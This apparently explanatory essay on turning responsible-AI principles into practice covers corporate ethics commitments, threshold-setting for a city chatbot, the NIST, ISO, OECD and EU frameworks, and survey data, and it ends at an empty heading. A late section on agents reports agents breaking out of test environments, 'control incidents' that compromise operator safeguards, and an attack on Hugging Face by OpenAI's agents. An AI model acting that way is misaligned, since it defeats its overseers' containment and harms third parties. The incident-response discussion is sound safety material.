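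A judge may reasonably want a rating to mean the same thing for every defendant, while a defendant who would never reoffend may object to a higher chance of a bad rating because of what others in the same group do. A critic might add that the records show arrests rather than crimes, so the recorded reoffending rate, p, may partly measure how the police behave. All three are arguing for fairness, so a court that has adopted fairness as a principle still has to choose between them.

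### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Medical ethics relies on equally abstract principles, and it has considerably influenced how doctors behave. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) attributed this influence to four things that medicine has and AI development lacks.

| | In medicine | In AI development in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Common aims, and duties to the people served | Doctors must put the patient's interests first | Companies answer mainly to shareholders, and nobody has the patient's place |
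| Professional history | The profession has revised detailed codes after past failures | Codes are short and theoretical, and developers come from many disciplines |
| Proven methods for applying principles | Ethics committees, precedents and review by peers | Methods exist, but researchers have studied them mostly in universities |
| Legal and professional accountability | A negligent doctor can be sued or lose their licence | A developer needs no licence, so has none to lose |

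The first difference remains, because a doctor has a fiduciary duty to the patient, while the company that built the bank's fraud detector has no such duty to the shopper, who isn't even its customer. Doctors also work under commercial pressure, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops hospitals from putting profit before patients.

A common aim may help less than this argument suggests. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people from law enforcement, business, research and survivor support who work on AI systems for fighting human trafficking. All wanted to reduce exploitation, but they disagreed about what that required. Police investigators tend to look for evidence that will support a prosecution, while support organisations tend to put the victim's safety first. Some software searches escort advertisements for signs of trafficking,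 but the same signs appear in advertisements by people who do sex work by choice. The software may therefore help find a victim but also expose someone else to police surveillance.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel doubt that "gap" is the right word for the distance between principle and practice, because it suggests people know what a principle requires and then fail to do it. In their account, people work out what a principle requires as they deal with particular data and users. Such disagreements persisted in their sample despite goodwill and a common cause. The sample is small, and they chose it for variety, so it can't show how common the disagreements are.

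Scandals shaped much of medicine's history as a profession. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazis' experiments on prisoners, and an American law on research ethics followed the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. AI has now had its own scandals, and a profession is beginning to form. Deng and colleagues found that studies since 2023 describe specialised jobs in responsible AI and, in some companies, routine tests for fairness. For some staff, good documentation counts towards their performance targets. But these are the practices of individual companies, which can abolish the jobs.

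The third difference, the lack of proven methods, has narrowed less than one might expect from the number of new tools. Mittelstadt pointed out that people have to translate a principle in stages, first into a rule for a particular field and then into a requirement for a particular system. At the bank, "be fair" might become "keep the rate of wrongful refusals similar across customer groups", and then "keep the difference below one percentage point". Each stage needs its own justification, because someone who accepts the principle may still reject the one-point limit.

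More than 100 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that guidance and tools for responsible AI were too abstract to apply. The tools can also mislead people. In one 2023 study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then tried to justify the model with the ones they picked. Since some of these measures conflict, a practitioner who tries enough of them will probably find one that makes the model look fair. Hardly any of the methods are proven in a strict sense, because only two of the 161 studies ran a controlled experiment.

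Accountability has changed the most, but mainly for companies, which now face the EU's AI Act and lawsuits such as California's against OpenAI. Individual developers are in much the same position as in 2019, when the worst penalty a computing society could impose was expulsion, which doesn't stop anyone from working. Mittelstadt proposed licensing developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with those who build face recognition for the police.

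The comparison with medicine has limits. One successful profession is not enough to show that all four conditions are necessary, and the Tuskegee study lasted until 1972 even though medicine had most of them. Mittelstadt accepts that principles have not been an unqualified success in medicine either. His argument is best read as a list of conditions that someone has to supply before principles can be expected to work.

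### An experiment with a code of ethics

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested directly whether reading a set of principles changes what people decide. They used the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society for computing. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just become lead developer at a fictional company.

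About half of the participants learned only that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others learned that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 scenarios, many based on real questions that developers had posted online. For each scenario, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for either students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly whenever it detected an emissions test. In that scenario, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write software that evades a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

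The experiment can't show that codes are useless. With groups of this size, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between professionals who had seen the code and those who hadn't only if the true difference was about 27 percentage points. They also needed stronger evidence because they were testing 11 scenarios. In a scenario about collecting users' data, for example, 59% of the professionals who had seen the code chose a particular action, compared with 46% of those who hadn't. That 13-point difference could be chance or a useful effect.

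The comparison was also demanding because the control group had heard that the company had strong ethical standards. The experiment therefore tested whether the code added anything to a general reminder to behave well. Participants read the code once, on their own, and reported what they would do, whereas managers in a real company might train people in a code and enforce it. Mittelstadt cites an analysis of many earlier studies which found that merely having a code has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour, but codes do have an effect when they are part of an organisation's culture and managers enforce them.

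In a secondary result, none of the 19 students who recognized the Volkswagen story would have written the software. McNamara and colleagues suggest that knowing about a real scandal may influence developers more than a code does. But students were not randomly assigned to know the story, so those who care about ethics may have read more news about it. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) similarly uses memorable stories to engage practitioners who aren't already motivated to work on responsible AI.

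### What practitioners say gets in the way

A questionnaire about an imaginary company doesn't capture the pressures people face in a real one. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI in industry. The most common problems were that nobody was accountable for the work, the company rewarded other things, and decision-makers reacted only to outside pressure. At a workshop on the early results, participants recommended that people at several levels of a company be able to veto a project.

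Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found that hostility was not the main problem. In their 25 interviews, mostly with people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies, the interviewees described product teams as agreeable and keen to help. Their recommendations still often went nowhere, for three reasons:

- Companies organised their work around product launches, so a check that might delay a launch was likely to be dropped.
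- Managers rewarded results they could measure. A team can show how much revenue a new feature earned, but it can't easily show how many people a fairness check saved from harm.
- Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that the ethics staff depended on. Since they had little formal authority, they had to start persuading people all over again.

As a result, the people who raised concerns took on personal risk, and those from marginalized groups took on the most. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, many of whom declined to be interviewed because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The interviewees may therefore not be typical, although it is hard to say whether those who declined had better or worse experiences.

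More recently, practitioners in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) also described workplaces that put fast, measurable results ahead of ethical reflection. More than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed report that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI work.

The profit motive does not explain all of this, because the BBC, a public service, had similar trouble. *Navigating the responsible AI landscape* (Cools, 2025) reports interviews with 22 BBC staff in late 2023, several years after the broadcaster adopted principles for machine learning. They all worked for an organisation strongly committed to its audience's trust, but each profession understood transparency differently. Data scientists took it to mean explaining where the data came from, and designers took it to mean labelling recommendations so that viewers knew why they were seeing them. Lawyers thought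 of documentation and compliance, while senior managers also considered what the BBC should not disclose.

Nobody was sure whose job it was to put the principle into practice. Different interviewees named the editorial policy staff, the lawyers and the responsible AI group, and one said that "everyone's responsibility leads to nobody's responsibility". Another said that some colleagues did not think about explaining an AI system until they had a prototype. The consequences could be serious. An editor recalled that the BBC's software had recommended a light-hearted programme about liposuction to people who had watched a documentary on eating disorders.

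Cools worked inside the BBC's responsible innovation team and found the first interviewees through a single contact there. These interviewees therefore probably knew more about the subject than most of their colleagues, which makes their confusion more telling. The BBC introduced a governance framework in January 2024, and according to the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, it now has staff dedicated to responsible AI.

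Organisations that only use AI have a further problem because their managers often can't see what staff do with it. In June 2026 the Institute of Business Ethics and the training company Acteon published a study based on interviews with senior leaders about generative AI. According to CheckPoint eLearning's *Why Good AI Principles Don’t Always Change Behaviour* (2026), some leaders described a pattern in which adopting AI seemed to matter more than using it responsibly, and some had no clear way to check how employees used it. A bank in this position might require its clerks to verify a chatbot's answers but never find out whether they do. Acteon sells training and so has an interest in finding that staff need more of it, but the leaders' admission that they can't check is credible because it doesn't flatter them.

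These accounts describe two different obstacles. The BBC's staff often didn't know what the principle required of them, and a more detailed principle would have helped. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed knew what they wanted to change but lacked the authority to do it. A more detailed principle would not have helped them unless it also gave someone the power to delay a launch.

### Promises that companies took back

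Some companies published commitments specific enough to follow. In 2018 Google's employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US defence department. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a set of AI principles, which included a list of applications it would not pursue, such as weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. An engineer asked to work on a weapon could point to the sentence that ruled it out. The following year, Mittelstadt cited protests at Google as a cause for hope.

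Google removed the list in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other goals. This is a serious argument, and many people outside the weapons industry accept it. But the new principles refer to human oversight, international law and human rights in general terms. Much military work is lawful, and an engineer with doubts about a weapon now has to argue about what those terms mean.

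Companies have also broken up the teams that were supposed to apply their principles. Meta did so in 2023, and Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team the same year during a round of 10,000 job cuts. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved a team studying how to control AI more capable than people, less than a year after promising the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Microsoft said it still had a separate office for responsible AI and was investing more in the subject. Meta and OpenAI said the work would continue elsewhere in each company.

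Spreading responsible AI work across teams can be sensible, and many of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed hoped it would become part of every team's job. But they also wanted the authority to stop projects. A researcher who moves from an ethics team to a product team may have more influence on the product, but will report to someone whose main concern is launching it.

Anthropic made the most demanding commitment, promising in 2023 to pause the development of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its main reason was that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

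On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February decision as evidence. By 24 November, more than 1,000 people had signed, from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster, so their objections presumably differed.

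As before, Anthropic's reason is the argument about rivals, and it is partly right, because keeping a promise isn't obviously responsible if it makes everyone less safe. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. The promise was valuable to outsiders because it was supposed to hold when pausing became difficult, which is also when a company has the strongest reasons to reconsider. If the argument is correct, no company can credibly promise to pause alone, and only a rule that binds all of them could give outsiders that assurance.

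Google's list and Anthropic's pause were useful because each specified what employees should not do in a particular situation, but this also made them hard to keep. A promise to "respect human dignity" is much easier to keep, and companies rarely need to withdraw it.

### Ethics washing

Ethics washing means using the language of ethics or responsibility to look good without changing conduct. Mittelstadt explains that it is tempting because a developer that signs a voluntary code with no clear obligations loses nothing, improves its reputation at once, and gives politicians a reason not to pass a law. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which organisations adopted tools for fairness or transparency mainly for public relations.

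Not every broken commitment is ethics washing. Google gave up a contract in 2018, so its principles accompanied a real change in conduct, even if the change did not last. A company can also be sincere but ineffective. Ali and colleagues use the sociological term "decoupling" for a gap between an organisation's formal policies and what it does or achieves. In one form, a bank adopts a fairness policy and nobody follows it. In another, staff follow the policy and fill in the fairness form for each new model, but the number of wrongful refusals stays the same. The second form is harder to notice because staff can honestly say they did what the policy required.

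Outsiders can't observe whether a company sincerely holds its principles, so it is more useful for them to ask whether a principle has ever made the company sacrifice something, for example by delaying a product, losing a customer or cancelling a project. A company that can't name an example after several years either has been very lucky that its projects never conflicted with its principles or has not been applying them.

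### What principles are good for

Some of these criticisms fault principles for not doing what principles can't do. Doctors in hospitals seldom reason directly from the four principles of medical ethics when they treat a patient. They rely on policies and precedents that other people developed with the principles in mind, and they use the principles as a common language for discussing hard cases. A bank's principles could work the same way. The clerk wouldn't need to read them if the person who wrote the clerk's instructions had read them.

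Principles also make people notice problems. According to Deng and colleagues, many practitioners in the United States and Britain first realized that responsible AI mattered when their company announced a policy on it, and Australian practitioners similarly credited their government's AI ethics principles. People need more than awareness to know what to do, but they won't test a fraud detector for fairness if they have never considered that it might be unfair.

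Rakova and colleagues describe earlier research on corporate privacy, which found that broad, ambiguous rules sometimes achieved more than detailed ones. Companies couldn't reduce the rules to a checklist, so they had to rely on the judgement of their privacy officers, who gained influence. This worked partly because regulators and the public were also pressuring the companies. Without outside pressure, an ethics officer who can only point to an ambiguous principle has little bargaining power.

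The best defence of principles is that they give people grounds for criticism. Google's decision in 2025 was news because of what the company had promised in 2018, and Anthropic's critics could cite its earlier commitment against it. McNamara and colleagues note that an employee can also cite a code when refusing an unethical task, which is easier than appealing to a private conviction. If the bank has promised to treat its customers fairly, the shopper can quote the promise in her complaint. But the clerk who reads the complaint still needs to know how many wrongful refusals are too many and who at the bank can act on them.

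## Turning a principle into a working procedure

A principle is operational when an organisation has turned it into tasks with an owner, a test, a threshold and a consequence for failure. A city that has promised reliable and fair AI might want a chatbot to answer residents' questions about benefits, such as whether they can keep their housing support if they take a part-time job. That promise alone wouldn't be enough for the chatbot's manager to decide whether to launch it.

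### From a promise to a launch decision

The manager can get there by writing down seven things, each of which involves a choice about what matters.

| Link in the chain | What the city might write | The value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The chatbot will be reliable and fair | These matter more than saving money |
| Requirement | Residents get correct answers in every language the city offers | Fairness here is about language, not age or disability |
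| Measure | The share of answers that benefits officers judge materially wrong, counted separately for each language | Which mistakes are serious enough to count |
| Threshold | Under 2% in each language | How many wrong answers residents should have to put up with |
| Named owner | The head of the benefits office, who can switch the chatbot off | Whose interests the person in charge is likely to protect |
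| Evidence | A dated record of the test questions, the answers and the officers' verdicts | How sure the city has to be, and who may see the record |
| What happens on failure | The city withdraws the chatbot in that language and compensates people who lost money | Who pays for mistakes |

The city might call an answer materially wrong if following it could cause a resident to lose money or miss a deadline. Wrong opening hours would then not count, although someone who took an unpaid morning off to visit a closed office might argue that the error lost them money.

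Errors need to be counted separately for each language because a low overall error rate can hide a high rate in one of them. Suppose the chatbot gives 9,500 answers a month in English, of which 1% are wrong, and 500 in Somali, of which 20% are wrong. That makes 195 wrong answers out of 10,000, or 1.95%. The chatbot would meet an overall limit of 2% even though a fifth of its Somali answers were wrong.

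The owner needs to watch the figures and have the power to stop the launch. Many of the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed lacked that power. A project manager whose bonus depends on the launch date would be a poor choice, because the test result will sometimes be ambiguous and the bonus could sway how they read it.

The judgements get harder to see as a principle becomes a procedure. Residents can argue about fairness at a public meeting, but few would notice that the word "materially" in a test plan had excluded half their complaints from the count.

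### How many questions to test

To check the threshold, the city could pick 150 questions at random from those that residents have asked in a language, and have officers grade the chatbot's answers. Suppose they find no material errors. If the true error rate were 2%, each answer would have a 98% chance of being acceptable, so the chance of 150 acceptable answers in a row would be

0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

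A chatbot with a 2% error rate would pass only about one time in 20, and a worse one would pass less often. In this sense, the city can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 2%. As a rule of thumb, the number of error-free answers needed is three divided by the error limit, so a 1% limit would require about 300.

This small test also fails most good chatbots. One with a true error rate of 1%, half the permitted level, would answer all 150 questions correctly only 22% of the time. A larger test can allow a few errors and still give the city the same 95% confidence.

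| Questions in each language | Errors allowed | Chance that a chatbot with a 1% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 22% |
| 313 | 2 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 79% |

Larger tests cost more, especially in languages that few benefits officers can read. A city that can't find anyone to grade 1,000 answers in Somali may run the small test, see the chatbot fail and withdraw it for Somali speakers only. English speakers then get instant answers while Somali speakers wait on the telephone, even though the same rule applied to both.

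Testing in several languages also makes it more likely that a bad chatbot will pass in at least one of them by luck. If its true error rate were 2% in all five of a city's languages, it would have about a 22% chance of passing the 150-question test in at least one. Repeating a failed test until the chatbot passes has the same effect, so the city should decide in advance how many attempts it will allow.

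### What the threshold leaves undecided

At 10,000 answers a month, an error rate of 2% means 200 wrong answers a month, or 2,400 a year. The city has in effect accepted this, but each resident who gets a wrong answer may still lose something. These residents need recourse, a way to challenge what happened and have it corrected. The city could keep a copy of each conversation so that a resident can prove what the chatbot told her, give her an officer to contact, and promise that she won't lose money by relying on a wrong answer.

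Many residents will never find out that the chatbot gave them a wrong answer. If it mistakenly tells a widow that she doesn't qualify for a payment, she probably won't apply. To reach her, the city would have to recheck a sample of answers and contact the people who received wrong ones. It can't contact them if it let them use the chatbot anonymously to protect their privacy.

The 2% could also consist entirely of one kind of question. If disability benefits make up 1.5% of all questions and the chatbot gets every one of them wrong, it can still meet the threshold. A chatbot that answers every difficult question with "please call the office" can also meet it, even though it isn't much use.

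The threshold also does not settle whether the chatbot is an improvement. If officers on the telephone give materially wrong answers 5% of the time, delaying a chatbot that does so 2% of the time harms residents, but if the officers' rate is 0.5%, launching the chatbot harms residents. The city may never have measured its officers' error rate. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its AI risk framework, lists the lack of a human baseline among the difficulties of measuring AI risk, along with measures that people oversimplify or game.

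The threshold is worth keeping despite these gaps, because without it the manager would have launched the chatbot after trying a few questions in English. But someone has to keep reading the complaints, since they may concern problems the test didn't measure.

### What NIST's framework makes an organisation do

None of the best-known frameworks would have given the city its figure of 2%. They differ in how much of the chain they make an organisation fill in. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions:

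- **Govern** covers policies, training, an inventory of AI systems and clear roles. Senior executives take responsibility for decisions about risk.
- **Map** establishes what the system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect. It gives the organisation enough information for an initial decision on whether to go ahead.
- **Measure** means testing the system before release and regularly afterwards. The organisation also records any risks that it can't or won't measure.
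- **Manage** means ranking the risks, acting on them and deciding whether to proceed. Somebody must have the job of switching off a system that doesn't perform as intended.

Under "manage", the city would have to consider alternatives that don't use AI, such as rewriting its leaflets. This is better than the approach of many toolkits, which assume that someone has already decided to build an AI system. Under "measure", the city would need a way for residents to report problems and appeal against outcomes.

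For many of the items, an organisation only has to examine something and record what it finds. The fairness item, for instance, is complete once the organisation has evaluated bias and documented the results, whatever they were. Another item requires the remaining risk to stay within the organisation's tolerance, but NIST "does not prescribe risk tolerance" because the acceptable level depends on the setting. That is sensible in a document meant for hospitals as well as online shops, but it means the organisation creating the risk often sets the limit. NIST recommends stopping when severe harm is already occurring, and it admits that using the framework won't by itself give an organisation the right incentives.

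The framework is voluntary, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page notes that a revision is under way.

### Management systems and impact assessments

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, has stricter documentation requirements. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to set objectives for its AI and check whether it meets them. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as India's *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024).

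Its clause on objectives closely resembles the city's chain. For each objective, the organisation must determine what it will do, what resources it will need, who is responsible, when the work will be finished and how the results will be evaluated. It must also set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, have designated managers approve the risks that remain, and carry out internal audits. If it leaves out any safeguard listed in an annex, it must justify the omission in writing.

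An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard. The certificate is evidence that the city has a process and follows it, but it doesn't show that the chatbot's answers are right. The standard requires objectives to be measurable only "if practicable" and lets the organisation write its own risk criteria. So a city that accepted 20% of answers being wrong could in principle conform, provided it broke no law, documented the limit and had a manager accept the risk.

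The standard also requires an impact assessment, which is valuable because the risk to the city and the harm to a resident can differ greatly in size. A wrong answer that costs a family a month's rent may cost the city nothing if the family never complains. The organisation has to consider the consequences for individuals, groups and societies, including those of foreseeable misuse. It has to repeat the assessment at planned intervals or when it plans significant changes. The organisation decides whether anyone outside it should see the result.

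A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, offers guidance on doing this. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025) describes impact assessment as a way to identify, evaluate and document effects throughout the life cycle. IEC's *Information technology* (2025) adds that the standard covers when to carry out an assessment and how to connect it to the management system. For the chatbot, a good assessment would include people who never use it. If the city moves half its telephone staff to other work, residents without internet access will wait longer for help, which testing the chatbot's answers could not show.

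### One company's version

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard is more specific, since the company wrote it for its own product teams. The second version, published in June 2022, divides six principles into 17 goals and lists what a team must do to meet each one. The team completes an impact assessment early in development, has reviewers approve it and updates it at least once a year. If a system could seriously affect someone's legal position or opportunities in life, the team must report it to a central office for further review.

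One fairness goal concerns the quality of service that different groups receive. The team identifies groups that might get worse service, then sets a minimum performance level for every group and a maximum difference between groups. A limit of 2% in each language would fit this goal well. The team still has to choose the number, but it must do so before release, when it can't yet adjust the target to match the result.

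Microsoft can enforce its standard more easily than NIST can enforce its framework, because Microsoft employs the people who have to comply. But Microsoft can also change the standard or grant exceptions, and customers have to rely on the company's own account of most of what happens inside it.

### The OECD's six steps

All these procedures start from an AI system or the organisation running it, whereas due diligence starts from the people a business may harm anywhere in its network of suppliers and customers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, applied this older method to AI in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published in February 2026. The guidance is voluntary for companies. All OECD member countries, 17 other governments and the EU support it, according to *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance* (Abelson and Bijelic, 2026).

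Suppose the company that built the city's chatbot decides to do so. It would take six steps, repeating them and often working on several at once:

1. **Build responsible conduct into policies and management.** The company gives senior managers responsibility for AI due diligence and sets thresholds for low, medium and high risk.
2. **Identify and assess harms.** It examines its own work and that of its business partners, starting where harm is most severe and most likely. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it.
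3. **Stop, prevent and reduce harms.** It might correct the chatbot, limit the topics it covers or suspend it. Bringing back a model that can demonstrably cause harm requires extensive testing.
4. **Track the results.** It checks whether its measures worked and looks for harms that it missed.
5. **Communicate.** It publishes what it found and did, and informs the people affected in a form they can use.
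6. **Provide remedy, or help others to provide it.** It tries to put people back in the position they would have been in without the harm.

A company's responsibilities depend on how it is involved in a harm. If it causes the harm, it should stop and remedy it. If it contributes substantially, it should end its contribution, remedy its share and press the others involved to act. If the harm is only directly linked to its products or services through a business partner, it should use its influence on that partner but doesn't have to provide the remedy itself.

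The guidance illustrates this with a company that sells software for monitoring workers. One customer, already fined for unlawful attacks on unions, uses the software to find and dismiss people who are organising a union. The seller has contributed to the harm because the intended use was likely to cause harm, the product lacked safeguards and the customer's record was a warning. But if a university obtains the software for a study and then secretly monitors its own staff, the seller has not contributed, because it had no reason to expect that use.

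These categories help assign responsibility for the shopper's declined card, which the bank and the developer blamed on each other. A developer that knew its detector often refused night-shift workers, and sold it without a warning, would have contributed to the harm even though the bank made the final decision. A company's category can also change over time. In another of the guidance's examples, a company buys images for a cancer detector from a supplier whose workers suffer psychological harm from labelling them. The company is only linked to that harm at first, but it may come to contribute if it keeps buying and does nothing about the harm.

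### What the guidance adds, and what its critics say

The OECD says its approach fills gaps in other frameworks, particularly on engaging stakeholders (people with rights or interests that a system may affect) and on remedy. The texts largely support this. In NIST's framework, the item on assessments has organisations consult affected communities "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". Under the OECD's guidance, people should receive complete and truthful information and be able to give their views before major decisions that may affect them. For the chatbot, benefit claimants would help decide what counts as materially wrong, rather than test a finished product.

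The guidance weakens this by accepting that a very large company with hundreds of AI systems may not be able to do it for each one, and that consulting on a particular product may be practical only for some high-risk uses. This is realistic, but it gives a reluctant company an easy excuse.

The OECD lists five forms of remedy: restoring the person's earlier position, compensation, rehabilitation, acknowledgement such as an apology, and guarantees that the harm won't happen again. For each step, the guidance includes a table of matching provisions in other frameworks, and the table on remedy has no entry for NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or the EU's AI Act. The omission is slightly unfair to NIST's framework, which does include appeals. But an appeal may only correct the city's answer, without compensating a family that lost its flat because of the first one.

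Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues had already argued for borrowing from business standards in this way in *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (2025). They pointed out that companies outside the technology sector, such as banks and retailers, often know these standards better than they know specialised AI frameworks. Their evidence is mainly their own experience as practitioners, several of them at Google, and they selected the advice they repeated most often. The paper therefore shows what experienced advisers believe, but it doesn't show whether due diligence reduces harm.

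OECD Watch, which represents civil society groups at the OECD, called the guidance useful but disappointing. It complained that the text doesn't describe the wide range of harms AI can do to people and the environment, doesn't address governments as users and possible abusers of AI, and only implies that other standards are weak on engagement and remedy. Trade unions similarly complained that the guidance omits these harms, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*.

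The OECD left out a full list so that the guidance wouldn't go out of date. This is a weak reason, because the OECD could have published a list separately and updated it. A company that has never thought about the people who label its data is unlikely to start because of a process that lets it choose its own priorities.

The other two complaints are only partly right. The guidance does advise companies to avoid helping to repress peaceful protest, and to consider leaving places where they can't respect human rights. It also acknowledges that existing frameworks cover engagement and remedy less thoroughly. But it doesn't name the frameworks that fall short, so readers have to infer which ones from the gaps in the tables.

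### What the law requires now

These frameworks are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The EU's AI Act is the most extensive law on AI, and its duties take effect in stages. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

| Rules under the EU's AI Act | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring | February 2025 |
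| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 |
| Informing people that they are dealing with a chatbot | August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products that already need safety approval | 2 August 2028 |

The city's chatbot must therefore already identify itself as a machine. It is probably not high-risk if it only answers general questions, but it would be if the city used it to decide who qualifies for a benefit. In that case, the Act would require risk management, record-keeping and human oversight from December 2027. The postponement gives organisations time to prepare, but it leaves people who apply for benefits, jobs or loans without those safeguards for 16 months longer than planned.

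Even then the Act won't supply the missing number, because it requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the details to technical standards and the developer. Allison-Hope and colleagues defend this division of labour in general terms, arguing that when technology changes, an industry can update a standard more easily than legislators can revise a law. But this works only if someone writes the standards, and delays in writing them were a main reason for the postponement.

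The Act gives the shopper little help. Its high-risk list includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness but excludes software that detects fraud. The EU's data protection law, in force since 2018, might help her more. It lets people contest certain decisions made entirely by machine and have a human review them. The decision has to affect them significantly, though, and a bank could argue that one declined payment doesn't. Ordinary law may also apply, as it did when a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's mistake.

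### When the system acts on its own

Suppose the city replaces its chatbot with an agent that fills in and submits benefit applications. The city would need to rethink the threshold, because the chance of an error grows with each step of a task. If an application takes 20 steps and the agent has a 2% chance of error at each, about 67% of applications (0.98²⁰) would be free of mistakes. The rest would contain an error unless the agent noticed and corrected it. The city should therefore test whole applications rather than single steps. A test of 150 applications without a material error would again give it 95% confidence that fewer than 2% go wrong.

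The owner also needs to know which agent did what, and with whose permission. If an application contains a false statement, the record has to show whether it came from the resident, an officer or the agent. In October 2026 NIST was publishing a series on identity, authentication and authorisation for agents, which includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Authentication means proving that an agent is the one it appears to be, and authorisation means deciding what it may do. The city might authorise its agent to submit a claim but not to withdraw one.

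An error rate is the wrong kind of limit for the most capable agents, because a developer can't reasonably accept its agents breaking out of their test environment as long as this happens in under 2% of tests. In the same month, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test such agents. It concerns "control incidents", in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise the limits or safeguards their operator imposed. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits this description.

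The practices follow five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They make the procedure for handling failure much longer than it was for the chatbot. A developer should prepare its staff and technical controls, and check that its monitoring works and is secure. After an incident, it should preserve the evidence, shut down the unwanted activity and strengthen the containment before any agent resumes work. It should also contact those affected, notify the government and share information publicly. These duties begin during training and testing, whereas the city could test its chatbot in private without endangering anyone.

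The city's agent is much less dangerous, but its mistakes are harder to undo than the chatbot's. A resident can check the chatbot's answer before acting on it, but a wrong application from the agent may already have stopped her payments by the time she finds the mistake. Making her approve each form before the agent sends it may not catch such mistakes, since she may have turned to the agent because she couldn't follow the form. It would probably help her more if the benefits office kept paying her until an officer had checked any change that would reduce her income.

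## What happened when organisations put responsible AI into practice

Most companies that answer surveys about responsible AI say they now have at least some procedures for it. In 2024 and 2025, Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed business leaders in several regions, though not in China, and scored their organisations' responsible AI practices on a four-point scale. Level 1 means an organisation has developed basic practices, level 2 that it is integrating them into its work, level 3 that it has everything necessary in place, and level 4 that it has a comprehensive system fully operating. The average rose from 2.0 in 2024 to 2.3 in 2025. In 2025, Asia-Pacific scored highest, at 2.5, and North America and Latin America scored lowest, at 2.2.

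The share of organisations without a responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%, and the share in which no department had the main responsibility for AI governance fell from 9% to 5%. In Stanford HAI's chart, the share that gave this responsibility to a specialised governance role rose from 14% to 17%, which differs from the statement in its summary that such roles "grew 17%".

The average rose even though work on fairness declined. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of organisations actively trying to reduce inaccuracy rose from 55% to 71%, while the share actively trying to improve equity and fairness fell from 29% to 22%. This may be because inaccurate software costs the company money, whereas unfair software mainly harms other people.

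Respondents most often blamed slow progress on gaps in knowledge and training (59%), followed by budgets (48%), uncertain regulation (41%) and technical limitations (38%). Only 14% blamed a lack of support from executives. Ethics staff interviewed by researchers complained much more about incentives and their own lack of authority. The difference may come from who answered, since business leaders are unlikely to name themselves as the obstacle.

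In both 2024 and 2025, only 8% of organisations reported an AI incident. Among those, the share rating their response excellent or good fell from 67% to 42%. These groups are small. The published percentages match 64 organisations in 2024 and 38 in 2025, so the fall in "excellent" ratings from 28% to 18% may be a drop from 18 organisations to seven. The overall decline is still rather large to be due to chance alone. Organisations may have handled incidents worse, or they may have learned enough to notice what they were doing badly.

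A quarter of the organisations in 2025 also said their policies had reduced the number of incidents. It is hard to see how so many could know this when only 8% had reported any incident the year before.

### Policies that companies hold and bypass

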